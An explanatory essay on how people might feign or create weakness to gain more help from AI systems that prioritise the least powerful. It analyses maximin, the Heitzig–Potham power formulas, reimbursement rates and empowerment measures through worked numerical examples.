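# Strategic self-disempowerment under AI systems that help the worst-off first

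## AI systems that help the least powerful first

Strategic self-disempowerment means looking weaker than one is, or making oneself weaker, to get more help. The temptation exists wherever a helper gives priority to the people who can do least for themselves, and administrators of welfare programmes have long known about it. The problem now also concerns artificial intelligence because some researchers propose AI systems that would give help this way.

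Suppose two neighbours, Ruth and Omar, share one AI assistant. It has ten hours a week for errands, paperwork and repairs, and its rule is to spend them on whichever neighbour can do less. Ruth has no car and very little money. Omar has a car, some savings and a brother who is a lawyer. Based on these facts, the assistant spends its ten hours on Ruth. Then Omar parks the car two streets away, moves the savings to an account the assistant cannot see, and stops mentioning his brother. The assistant now takes him for the weaker of the two and gives him all ten hours, so Ruth gets none, even though Omar still has everything he had before.

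Omar could also get the hours by selling the car and spending the money on a holiday. That would be real disempowerment, which means actually giving up, destroying or failing to build one's power. Hiding the car is feigned disempowerment, which means looking weaker than one is while keeping one's real power. Turning down a free evening course because a qualification would mean losing the assistant's attention is also real disempowerment. It is probably the hardest kind to spot, since to an observer it looks the same as not wanting to take the course.

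Better information would stop people from feigning weakness but not from actually disempowering themselves. An assistant that knew everything about Omar's means would correctly conclude that he needs more help now that he has no car.

### Power, maximin and leximin

Power here means a person's ability to achieve any of a wide range of goals they might have. Ruth may be happier than Omar and still have less power, because power concerns options rather than contentment. Formulas express power in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of goals a person can reliably achieve. Someone who can reliably choose among four outcomes has 2 bits of power, and someone who can choose among eight has 3. An AI system has to estimate power from what it observes, and the procedure it uses is its power measure. Hiding the car lowers Omar's measured power but doesn't change his actual power. A worst-off-first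 AI is a system that prioritizes helping the people with the least measured power.

The strictest rule of this kind is maximin. Jacob Barrett's *Is Maximin Egalitarian?* defines it as the principle that one outcome is more just than another if the worst-off person in it is better off. Gains to anyone else don't count, however large, so many outcomes tie. Amartya Sen (1974) describes the usual way of breaking ties, which is to compare the second worst-off people when the worst-off are equally well off. The rule that continues this way, through the third worst-off and beyond, is called leximin. For example, maximin ranks a group of three people with powers of 1, 3 and 3 bits equal to a group with 1, 2 and 9 bits. Leximin ranks the first group higher because its second worst-off person has 3 bits rather than 2, and the 9 bits in the other group don't affect the ranking.

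Maximin owes its place in economics largely to the political philosopher John Rawls, whose "difference principle" judges a society by how its least advantaged members fare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, economists were slow to notice that Rawls applied the principle to primary goods, meaning all-purpose resources such as income and opportunities, and not to people's satisfaction. A rule about power is therefore closer to Rawls's principle than a rule about happiness would be, though it still isn't quite the same. *Who are the least advantaged? (2006)* points out that the difference principle gives priority to a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off, although several natural ways of drawing the group's boundary lead back to something close to leximin. If help goes to a group, Omar only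 has to look like a member of it, whereas under strict maximin he has to look weaker than Ruth.

### Reasons to build such a system

Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, researchers at Google DeepMind, told the magazine Nautilus that AI systems without a purposeful direction are likely to benefit mostly people who are already well off, and called giving priority to the worst-off "a good starting point". Gabriel's earlier paper *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on political philosophy to argue that norms of justice apply directly to some AI systems, and that the fair outcomes those norms require call for specific attention to the worst-off.

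An assistant that helps only one person can leave others with less power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help a single user in small grid worlds. A bystander lost influence over the surroundings in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective.

Some methods for making one model serve many people with conflicting preferences also protect the worst-off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment (2026)* describes a family of methods that maximise welfare subject to limits on what may happen to individuals and groups. One special case is max-min protection of the worst-off person.

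### What people chose in the harvesting experiments

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would choose such a rule. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants and analysed the responses of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. The veil of ignorance is Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what their own position in it will be.

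Each participant was one of four harvesters with separate fields, some thick with trees and some sparse, and could earn a bonus for every tree from their own field. The other three harvesters were bots, though in four of the studies the participants believed they were people. An AI assistant could add to the harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. It could either collect trees for the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round" or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant working in the dense fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while the rest chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

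Most people behind the veil told the assistant to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, the odds of that choice were 9.3 times the odds among people who knew their field, but the sample was small and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The second and third studies were much larger, so their odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2 are a better guide. In the fourth, participants knew that the other players were bots, and the ratio was still 4.5. The veil had no statistically significant effect in the fifth study, which kept the bar charts of outcomes but replaced the verbal descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary for the DeepMind website, overstates the pattern by describing it as consistent across all five versions.

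People who chose behind the veil were also fairly likely to keep to their choice. After the round, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would want in a further, hypothetical round. Some participants had gained from choosing to help the disadvantaged but would now lose by it. Among them, in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Fairness seems to have been the main motive. In the first study, by the researchers' measure, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent.

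The experiments don't show how people behave once the rule is in force, because participants had no way to game it. They got their fields at random, and the assistant's help depended on the field. In four of the five studies they did no harvesting and only saw a chart of the result. In the third study they steered a figure around a field for 60 seconds, but harvesting slowly to look needy would not have brought them more help, because the assistant replayed one of four recorded routes for each principle. Under the principle of helping the disadvantaged, those routes led mainly to the two sparser fields, whatever the players did, so a player in a dense field could finish last and still get no help. Harvests differed from the expected order so often that Weidinger and colleagues excluded 421 participants from the analysis of who kept to their principle.

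The studies measured support for helping the least powerful first among people who could not exploit the rule and had no reason to worry that others would. It is unclear whether they would still support it if a few people gave up power to get help sooner.

### The Heitzig–Potham formulas

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, specify a worst-off-first objective in enough detail to calculate with. They start from single goals and work up to whole populations, deriving most of the formulas from axioms about the properties a measure of power should have. Their system considers every goal a person might have rather than trying to find out what that person actually wants, on the grounds that people's goals change and observers cannot reliably identify them. They define a goal as the set of world states in which it is attained, such as all the states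 in which Ruth's roof does not leak.

The bottom layer is C, the discounted chance that a person attains a given goal. C equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if it is out of reach. Otherwise, it equals γ times the expected value of C one step later, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that lowers C the longer the goal takes. With γ = 0.9, a goal that Ruth is certain to reach in exactly two steps has C = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A goal with an even chance of being reached at the next step, and no chance after that, has C = 0.45.

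The expectation covers the likely actions of the person in question (including ordinary mistakes), other people, and the AI system itself. C therefore includes help that the system is going to give, unlike unaided power, which is the power a person would have if the system stopped helping.

The next layer adds up one person's goals to give their individual power, I:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sign Σ means a sum over all the goals on the list, and the logarithm to base 2 converts the result into bits. If Omar can attain eight goals for certain, each C is 1, the sum is 8, and I = 3. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. With that value, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, puts four outcomes within reach at a chance of one half each, which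 gives 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. With ζ = 1 both choices would score 1 bit, and the score would not reflect that luck decides half the matter in the second choice.

The paper's main argument for setting ζ = 2 is symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens has log₂ k bits. If pure chance picks the outcome instead, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is the exact opposite, −log₂ k, only when ζ = 2. This is perhaps more an appeal to elegance than a proof that 2 is right.

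The third layer combines everyone's individual power into an aggregate, P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This time the sum runs over people. The inequality aversion ξ (xi), a number greater than 0, sets how much more weight weaker people get. Suppose Ruth has 2 bits, Omar has 3, and ξ = 1. Ruth contributes 2⁻² = 0.25 to the sum and Omar contributes 2⁻³ = 0.125, so P = −log₂ 0.375, or about 1.42. Giving Ruth one more bit would raise P to 2, while giving it to Omar would raise P only to about 1.68, so a system that uses this formula to decide who gets the bit would give it to Ruth.

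Heitzig and Potham say that larger values of ξ protect the least empowered more. Under the formula, a very small gain in power counts 2^ξ times as much if it goes to someone one bit weaker, which is twice as much at ξ = 1 and about a thousand times as much at ξ = 10. P approaches maximin as ξ rises. Dividing P by ξ does not change how it ranks outcomes. If there are n people and the weakest has m bits, the sum in P lies between 2^(−ξm) and n times that amount, so P/ξ lies between m − (log₂ n)/ξ and m. As ξ grows, these bounds converge on m, the weakest person's power. If two outcomes leave the weakest person with equal power, the equal terms cancel and the next-weakest person's power decides the comparison, so for large enough ξ the ranking also matches leximin.

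| ξ | Weight of a small gain to someone one bit weaker | P/ξ for Ruth (2 bits) and Omar (3 bits) | People whose gains cannot offset one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.415 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.943 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1.9999 | 1,023 |

The last column comes from a result that Heitzig and Potham prove about a person's last bit, the final yes-or-no choice still open to them. If others start at 1 bit each, gains of any size to as many as 2^ξ − 1 of them cannot make up for taking that choice away from one person. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), sets ξ = 1, the lowest value that gives this protection against one other person's gains. That setting is much less strict for people who have many options. It is worth taking one option from someone who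 has a great many to give two to another person who has equally many, or five to someone who has twice as many.

P is a soft version of maximin, and the sum inside it has the form that economists associate with the "priority view" in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view holds that the badly off deserve priority because of how badly off they are, not because others have more. Each person's term in the sum depends only on how much power that person has, not on how they came to have it. So Omar, after selling his car, counts the same as someone who never had a car if their options are the same.

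The system combines P over all future moments into a long-term score, with extra parameters that penalise uneven and uncertain futures. It then picks actions at random, giving higher-scoring actions a greater probability. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid strict maximisation because any measure of power will probably miss something, and maximising it could do damage.

### How people respond in the model

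Each of these calculations needs a prediction of what people will do, which the Heitzig–Potham model takes as an input. For each state of the world and each goal a person might have, a behaviour model gives the probability of every action. The state can reflect what the system has done before, so people can adapt. If the assistant has ignored Omar for a month, the model can have him stop asking. But people in the model do not reason from the policy itself, for example by deciding to look weak because the system helps whoever looks weakest. Heitzig and Potham explicitly do not assume a best response to the system's policy, meaning the behaviour that would serve a person best given how the system will act. Their reason is that people do not observe the policy.

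In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also give a practical reason for working out human behaviour first and the system's policy second. This order avoids two well-known problems, that games can have several equilibria and that learning is difficult when each side's behaviour keeps changing while the other learns. This is a sensible simplification for a first theory. A modeller could still add gaming by hand, as a habit people form after seeing who gets help. But the framework would not produce gaming by itself, so it cannot predict how much gaming a given ξ would provoke.

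The claim that people do not observe the policy is also in tension with another result in the 2026 paper. Heitzig and Potham show that their system would make binding, public commitments about its future behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. Their proof covers a single, perfectly rational person, who has no rival for the system's help. With two people, the same openness has a drawback, because a public commitment to help the weaker neighbour lets Omar work out exactly what he would gain by hiding the car.

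The simulations don't test strategic self-disempowerment. The 2025 version was tested in a small grid world, where the system learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way, but it had only one simulated human to help. Yang and colleagues simulated two people but held their behaviour fixed to isolate the assistant's effect. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break their approach and for game-theoretic study of how people influence one another's power. They don't list people lowering their own power as an open problem. The closest problem they list is "performative prediction", in which a forecast changes the behaviour it is about.

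## When being weaker brings more help than it costs

The opening example exaggerates the temptation by having the assistant give all ten hours to whichever neighbour looks weaker. An assistant that can divide its hours would help Ruth only until she caught up with Omar, and then raise both together. This method, filling from the bottom, uses a fixed amount of divisible help to raise the lowest person, then the lowest two together, and so on until the help runs out.

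Helping the worst-off first is a familiar rule in the economics of poverty. In *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, Fields and Bourguignon (1997) ask how a government should divide a fixed budget to reduce poverty as much as possible. A common family of poverty measures raises each person's shortfall below the poverty line to a power α. For every α above 1, the best policy is to spend the whole budget on the poorest people and bring as many of them as possible up to one common income. If the government only wanted fewer people below the line, it would instead help those just under it, and a very poor person would then gain by looking less poor.

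### Four neighbours and six units of help

Suppose Ruth has 2 units of power, and her neighbours Omar, Ines and Paul have 4, 9 and 12. The AI system has 6 units of help to give, and each unit raises the recipient's power by one unit. If everyone is honest, the system uses 2 units to bring Ruth up to Omar's level and splits the other 4 equally between them, so both end at 6. Ines and Paul get nothing.

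Now suppose Omar destroys 2 units of his power. He and Ruth both start at 2, and the same 6 units of help raise each of them to 5. Omar ends only 1 unit lower, because he gets 3 units of help instead of 2. Ruth also ends 1 unit lower, though she did nothing.

If Omar hides the 2 units instead, the system has the same information and gives the same help. Ruth again ends at 5, but Omar really has 7.

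Ines can also gain by hiding some of her 9 units. Hiding the first 3 brings her nothing, because nobody who appears to have 6 or more gets help. If she hides 5, she appears to have 4, and the system lifts her, Ruth and Omar to a measured level of 5.33. She gets 1.33 units of help and actually ends with 10.33. If she hides all 9, the system gives her 4 units and Ruth 2, which leaves nothing for Omar. Ines then has 13 units, more than Paul.

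| What happens | Ruth | Omar | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Omar destroys 2 units | 5 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Omar hides 2 units | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Ines destroys 5 units | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 12 |
| Ines hides 5 units | 5.33 | 5.33 | 10.33 | 12 |
| Ines hides all 9 units | 4 | 4 | 13 | 12 |

*Real power after the system has given its help.*

If k people get help, they all end at the same measured level, which is their combined measured power plus the total help, divided by k. When one of them lowers their measured power by d, that level falls by d/k. If they really lost d, they end up d/k worse off, but if they only hid it, they still have the d units on top of the new level, so they gain d − d/k. This assumes that the same k people get help before and after the change. A change large enough to alter who gets help, like the one Ines makes, has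 to be worked out in stages.

### The reimbursement rate

The reimbursement rate is the share of a loss of measured power that extra help makes up. Under filling from the bottom, it is 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of people the system helps. The rate is 50 per cent for two people, 90 per cent for ten, and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. When the system helps many people, a person who becomes weaker therefore loses almost no measured power once the extra help is counted.

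The same calculation works for other allocation rules. The rate r is the extra help a person gets when their measured power falls by d, divided by d, with everyone else's situation held fixed. Hiding d units gains the person r × d, while destroying them causes a net loss of (1 − r) × d. Feigned disempowerment therefore benefits the person whenever help falls as measured power rises, unless lying has serious drawbacks or the system is likely to detect it. Real disempowerment produces a net gain in power only if r is greater than 1. This never happens when help is filled from the bottom, because r is then 1 − 1/k, which is always less than 1.

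The risk of being caught deters some people more than others. Suppose the system refuses all help to anyone it catches. Omar ends with 6 units if he is honest. Hiding 2 units leaves him with 7 if he isn't caught and 4 if he is, so he gains on average as long as his chance of being caught is below one in three. Ines would have received no help anyway, so she loses nothing if she is caught, however likely that is.

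A designer can also stop asking about things that people can easily lie about. *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to set cash transfers to poor households. It predicts each household's living standard from characteristics that officials can check, because surveying everyone's consumption would be too expensive and would give people a reason to misreport it. In the 23 countries studied, cutting extreme poverty to 1 per cent this way would cost $170 billion a year, which is 5.5 times what the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost if everyone's living standards were visible. The model assumes that households' own living standards don't respond to the transfers, so it can't show whether people would actually make themselves poorer to receive more.

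A high reimbursement rate also acts as a tax on improvement, since the system withdraws help from people who get stronger. Australia shares tax revenue among its states in a similar way. The Productivity Commission's report *Horizontal fiscal equalisation* describes the practice at the time as bringing every state up to the fiscal capacity of the strongest one. Under full equalisation, a state with a tenth of the population that earned an extra $100 million in mining royalties would gain only about $10 million. CCIWA's *PC GST Submission* (2026), from a Western Australian business lobby, argues that the rules in force before 2018 discouraged states from developing their economies for this reason. The lobby has a stake in the matter, and the incentive doesn't by itself show that any state left a mine undeveloped.

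### When giving up power pays

The most common reason real disempowerment benefits people is probably that they care about things other than power. Suppose an evening course would add 3 units to Omar's power but take effort that he counts as a loss of 1 unit. Without the AI system, he would take the course. But if the system is helping ten people, including him, it would cut his help by 2.7 units once he qualified. His power would then rise by only 0.3 units, which isn't worth the effort.

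If all ten people face the same choice and all skip the course, each ends up with 3 units less power and saves effort worth 1. They would all be better off if everyone took the course, but each person individually does better by skipping it.

Some programmes have no fixed budget and top everyone up to a set line, so the reimbursement rate below the line is 100 per cent. Besley and Kanbur (1990), in *The Principles of Targeting*, call this the "ideal solution" to poverty if people's behaviour doesn't change, because no money goes to anyone who doesn't need it. But it also works as a 100 per cent tax on the earnings of the poor, so everyone below the line does better by not working. If incomes were spread evenly between zero and the line, the average top-up would be half the line. If everyone below the line stopped working, it would be the whole line, and the programme would cost twice as much.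 Besley and Kanbur add that the difference would have to come from higher taxes on richer people, who would then have less reason to work as well.

Real disempowerment can also leave someone better off when the help lasts longer than the loss. Suppose Omar lends his car to his brother for a month, which lowers his power by 2 units, and the system's help that month goes toward something durable, such as training. During the month he has 5 units instead of 6. When the car comes back he has 7, the same as if he had hidden it. He comes out ahead if the benefit of the training lasts more than two months from the day he lent the car. With ten people sharing the help, the benefit only has to last about 11 per cent longer than the loan.

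A forward-looking power measure makes this strategy harder. Under the Heitzig–Potham measure, a system that expected Omar to get his car back in a month would lower its estimate of his power only slightly. To seem much weaker, he would have to hide the terms of the loan, so he would also be feigning weakness.

The power measure may also weight things differently from how the person values them. Omar might have a licence to drive lorries that he never intends to use. If he gave it up, he would lose nothing he cares about, but his measured power would fall because the Heitzig–Potham measure counts every possible goal. Help can also be worth more to him than the measure records, for example if he enjoys the assistant's company.

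One inequality covers these cases. Let w be the worth to Omar of each unit of power he gives up, v the worth to him of each unit of help, and b any side benefit, such as leisure. Giving up d units pays if

r × v × d + b > w × d

If v and w are equal and there is no side benefit, the condition reduces to r > 1. If two people share the help, r is 50 per cent, and Omar is tempted only if a unit of help is worth more than twice as much to him as a unit he gives up. If ten people share it, a unit of help has to be worth only about 11 per cent more.

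### Help that comes in one piece

The reimbursement rate can rise far above 100 per cent when the system can't divide the help. A flat, a job or an operation goes to one person or another, whereas an AI assistant may be able to split its time finely.

Suppose Ana has 3 bits of power and Ben has 4, and the system can offer one of them a place on a training programme that would give Ana 1 more bit or Ben 4 more. A system that uses the formula for P gives the place to the person whose gain reduces the sum inside the formula more. With inequality aversion ξ = 0.5, helping Ben reduces the sum by 0.188 and helping Ana reduces it by 0.104, so Ben gets the place without weakening himself. With ξ = 1, the reductions are 0.0586 for Ben and 0.0625 for Ana, so Ben narrowly loses the place if he doesn't weaken himself.

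Ben can reverse this decision by giving up about 0.1 bit. His 4 bits correspond to 16 options. Giving up one ties him exactly with Ana, and giving up two gets him the place. The 4 bits he gets in return are roughly 40 times what he gives up.

Under maximin, Ben has to weaken himself more, because the system helps Ana as long as she is the weaker of the two. He must drop just below her, which means giving up a little over 1 bit, but he still gets 4 bits in return.

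| Inequality aversion | Who gets the place if both are honest | What Ben must shed to get it | Ben's power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.5 | Ben | nothing | 8 bits |
| ξ = 1 | Ana | just over 0.09 bits | 7.9 bits |
| ξ = 2 | Ana | just over 0.80 bits | 7.2 bits |
| ξ = 3 | Ana | just over 0.94 bits | 7.1 bits |
| Maximin | Ana | just over 1 bit | just under 7 bits |

Stronger inequality aversion can therefore give Ben a reason to weaken himself, but it also increases how much power he must give up. Below about ξ = 0.95, he has no reason to do it because the system already gives enough weight to his large gain. Just above that value, he has a reason, and the required loss is at its smallest. The loss grows as ξ rises but never exceeds his lead over Ana, which is 1 bit and small compared with his gain of 4. Under maximin, real disempowerment benefits anyone to whom the help is worth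 more than their lead over the weakest person. In a large population, many people near the bottom probably have very small leads.

The damage also grows with ξ. With ξ = 1, Ben's trick lowers P from 3 to about 2.95, a small loss by the system's own standard. Under maximin, the trick leaves the weakest person with 3 bits instead of the 4 they would have had if both people had been honest.

Ana might respond by giving up some power herself. The place is worth 1 bit to her, so she has no reason to give up more than that, while Ben could give up as many as 4. Whoever misses out still loses the power they gave up, so Ana could end up worse off than if she had never competed. If Ben hid his power instead of giving it up, he would lose none of it and end with the full 8 bits.

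### Inequality aversion when help is divisible

When the system can divide the help and a unit does as much for one person as for another, every positive value of ξ leads to filling from the bottom, as every α above 1 does for Fields and Bourguignon. P rises most when the next small amount goes to whoever has the least power at that moment. Even with ξ = 0.01, a small gain counts 0.7 per cent more if it goes to someone one bit weaker, so the weaker person gets it. Lowering ξ to a smaller positive value would therefore not reduce Omar's reimbursement rate.

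This assumes that the system reliably picks the split with the highest score. The Heitzig–Potham system chooses partly at random, and lower values of ξ shrink the differences between scores. At lower ξ it would therefore fill from the bottom less often, which weakens the link between looking weak and getting help.

Heitzig and Potham's derivation shows that if two people start out alike and each extra unit of a resource adds no more power than the last, the system splits the resource evenly whatever ξ is. So their statement that larger values of ξ make the split more equal can't be true in general. They think constant returns are plausible for money spent on paying others to make independent choices in the spender's favour. In a more detailed version of that example, the returns neither rise steadily nor fall steadily, and the system still chooses the even split.

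The value of ξ does matter when help works better in large amounts. In one of the paper's examples, two otherwise identical people share one unit of resources, and each person's power is the square of what they receive. With ξ = 1, the system gives everything to whoever is very slightly weaker. That person gains a full bit of power, far more than the tiny real loss needed to become the weaker one. By the same formula, an even split becomes the better choice once ξ passes about 3.5, but a small real loss of power still brings a larger gain in help until ξ reaches about 5.8.

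Dividing the help removes Ben's reason to destroy power, even if the help does much more for him than for Ana. Suppose they can split the training, and any given share of it does four times as much for Ben. With ξ = 1, the best split gives Ana 60 per cent and Ben 40 per cent, which brings them to 3.6 and 5.6 bits. Higher values of ξ shift the training towards Ana, until she gets all of it under maximin. But as long as both of them get some, Ben's reimbursement rate is 80 per cent whatever ξ is. If he threw away 1 bit at ξ = 1, he would end at 5.4 bits, 0.2 lower than if he had kept it. When there was only one training place, at the same ξ, he gained almost 4 bits by giving up 0.1. Even with divided training, he would still gain by hiding power.

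### Who loses

The system in the four-neighbour example always has 6 units of help, so anything a person gains by hiding power comes out of someone else's share. When Omar hides 2 units, he gains 1 and Ruth loses 1. When Ines hides 5, she gains 1.33, and Ruth and Omar each lose 0.67. Paul loses nothing in either case because he was never going to get help. Real disempowerment also leaves the other people getting help worse off. If one of k people getting help destroys d units of their own power, each of the others ends d/k lower.

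In a large group, people are unlikely to notice these losses or complain about them. If one person among a thousand hides 10 units, each of the others loses a hundredth of a unit. But if a hundred people do it, each honest person loses a whole unit.

The weakest people also have the least to hide. Suppose all four neighbours hide everything they have. The system detects no power in any of them and gives each 1.5 units. Ruth ends with 3.5, Omar with 5.5, Ines with 10.5 and Paul with 13.5. Besley and Kanbur treat equal payments to everyone as the opposite extreme from perfect targeting, but here the system makes equal payments because it targets perfectly on what it can detect. Compared with the honest outcome, Ruth has 2.5 units less and Omar has half a unit less.

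Ruth would do even worse if she stayed honest while the others hid everything. The system would then use all 6 units to lift the other three from an apparent 0 to her level of 2, and she would get no help.

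## What lowers each measure of a person's power

In the examples so far, hiding or destroying 2 units of power lowered Omar's measured power by exactly 2 units. The actual drop would depend on how the AI system measures power. Some acts that require almost no sacrifice from a person lower one measure by several bits and leave another unchanged.

### Channel capacity

Channel capacity measures what a person's actions could achieve, whatever the person actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a goal that could guide any animal or robot, and AI researchers usually mean this measure when they write about "empowerment". The measure treats an agent's actions as messages sent through a channel, and its sensor readings some steps later as the messages received. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits that the sensor readings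 reveal about the actions. It depends partly on which actions the agent tends to choose. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce, so it depends only on what each action would lead to. If Omar could bring about any one of eight distinguishable results with certainty, his channel capacity is 3 bits, even if he always chooses the same result.

*Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) explains that only the potential flow of information counts, not whether the agent uses it. Pretending to be clumsy doesn't lower Omar's capacity, then, if the system knows the true dynamics. But the system has to learn those dynamics. It can learn how far a car goes by watching other drivers, while it may never discover that Omar speaks Portuguese unless he speaks it.

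Klyubin and colleagues count only results that occur within a fixed number of steps, so Omar could also lower his score by moving his savings to an account with a notice period just longer than that. He would still own the money, but nothing it could buy would count. The definition also counts only results that the agent can perceive, so a person could lower this version of the score by, for example, never checking whether a standing order had gone through.

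Capacity also includes results that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a small world with four goals, a board of seven switches and three time steps. The person's capacity is 9 bits when the board works but all four goals are blocked, and only 3.7 bits when the board is frozen but all four goals are within reach.

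A person can therefore sometimes lower their capacity a lot by giving up something of little value. Suppose Omar can still choose among his eight results, and also has a panel of ten lamps that he can switch on in any pattern. The panel adds 10 bits, for a total of 13. If he smashes it, he loses only the ten lamps, but his capacity falls to 3 bits.

### Goal attainment and faked incompetence

The Heitzig–Potham measure depends on how likely a person is to reach each goal when they try, according to a model of how well they act. If Omar can reach eight goals for certain, he has 3 bits by this measure too. Suppose he botches half his attempts while the assistant is watching, each time getting one of the other seven results. If the assistant concludes that he succeeds only half the time, then C, his chance of reaching a goal, is ½ for all eight. With ζ = 2, the sum is 8 × (½)² = 2, so his power,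 counting only those eight goals, is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His channel capacity is still 3 bits because it is computed from the true dynamics.

A success rate of q on every goal lowers the score by 2 × log₂(1/q) bits, however many goals there are. In the earlier example, Ben had 16 options and wanted the training place that would otherwise go to Ana. With ξ = 1, he needed to lower his score by just over 0.09 bits, which he could do by failing slightly more than 3 per cent of the time. Under maximin, he would have to fail about 30 per cent of the time. This assumes that the system still expects the training to add 4 bits. A 3 per cent failure rate would look like ordinary carelessness, and Ben could choose to fail at things that don't matter to him.

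Heitzig and Potham sketch a behaviour model in which people act partly from habit and partly by deliberate but imperfect choice. A number β sets how reliably people choose well. When only one of k options is right, a person picks it with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). They suggest estimating β from observations, and cite work by Safari and colleagues on classifying mental workload from brain recordings. Such recordings may be harder to fake than clumsiness, but few people would want their assistant to have them.

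Picking the right option among eight half the time implies that e^β = 7. If the system used the same β for a choice among 64 options, it would estimate that Omar succeeds one time in ten. He would then score about −0.6 bits on those 64 goals, even if he could reach all of them and the correct score would be 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary between situations, so clumsiness in the kitchen would not affect the estimate of how Omar handles money. The system would then need separate evidence for each situation.

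Faking incompetence may get Omar more help, but he would also have to put up with being treated as incompetent, because the system adapts its help to how competent a person appears. Heitzig and Potham calculate that when ζ = 2, their system would offer a person about e^β − 1 options to avoid overwhelming them, which is six for Omar. It would also ask someone who makes a mistake one time in ten to confirm an order once before carrying it out. By the same formula, someone who makes a mistake one time in five would have to confirm twice.

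A worse drawback of ignoring performance is that the measure misses real cognitive limits. A person with dementia has the same channel capacity as a healthy neighbour with the same flat, phone and savings, so a system using that measure would give them no priority. As Heitzig and Potham point out, an assistant that maximised channel capacity would also offer as many options as possible and have no reason to ask for confirmation. To notice that someone needs simpler choices, a system has to look at how well they choose, and Omar can choose badly on purpose.

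Some machines already adjust their help to a person's performance. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* describes robots for arm therapy that step in when a patient's performance falls below an acceptable level. Therapists worry about "slacking", which *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the robot keeps errors small. A system that judged patients' ability by their effort would underestimate the ability of those who slack, even though they aren't pretending.

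The evidence on how common slacking is comes from very few people. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* reviews a study of nine stroke survivors in which only a few, the least impaired, showed significant slacking. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* followed two patients over five trials, and the robot's help did not increase as it would have if they had been slacking. The least impaired would plausibly slack most, since they have the most ability in reserve, but a sample of nine is too small to establish that.

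### Estimates learned from behaviour

Computing what a person could do is often too hard, so researchers estimate it. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built what they believe was the first assistant to use empowerment successfully with real people. Their method simulates random actions and measures the variance of the end states. Omar can't lower this estimate by acting clumsy, because the simulated actions aren't his. But the variance depends on how far apart the end states are as well as how many there are, so giving up one distant destination could lower the estimate more than giving up several nearby ones.

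In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure power by the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under that person's current behaviour. They call this effective empowerment. They use current behaviour because an assistant has samples of what people do now, but none of what they would do if they acted differently.

With this estimate, a person can look weak just by being predictable. If Omar chooses evenly among his eight results, he has 3 bits. If he picks his favourite nine times out of ten and spreads the rest of his choices evenly over the other seven, he has 0.75 bits. If he always picks his favourite, he has 0 bits, because his choice was already certain. Botching half his attempts doesn't lower the estimate as long as his mistakes are spread evenly over the other results, because his behaviour is as varied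 as before.

| What Omar does | Channel capacity | Goal attainment (ζ = 2) | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses evenly among eight results | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Botches half his attempts | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaves four of the results unused | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Always chooses the same result | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Really gives up four of the results | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Measured power in bits, if the system knows the true dynamics and takes Omar's behaviour at face value.*

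Yang and colleagues, who also use effective empowerment, illustrate it with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They write that the person with the key has more effective empowerment even without choosing to leave. By their formula, this is true only if that person sometimes uses the key, because actions with zero probability add nothing to the mutual information. Omar can therefore lower his effective empowerment by leaving his car in the garage while the assistant collects its data, without hiding or selling it. If the assistant collects data all the time, he has to do without the car all the time, which is nearly as bad for him as selling it. Because the measure ignores unused options, it also makes people with simple tastes look weak, such as someone who could drive anywhere but prefers to walk to the same café every morning.

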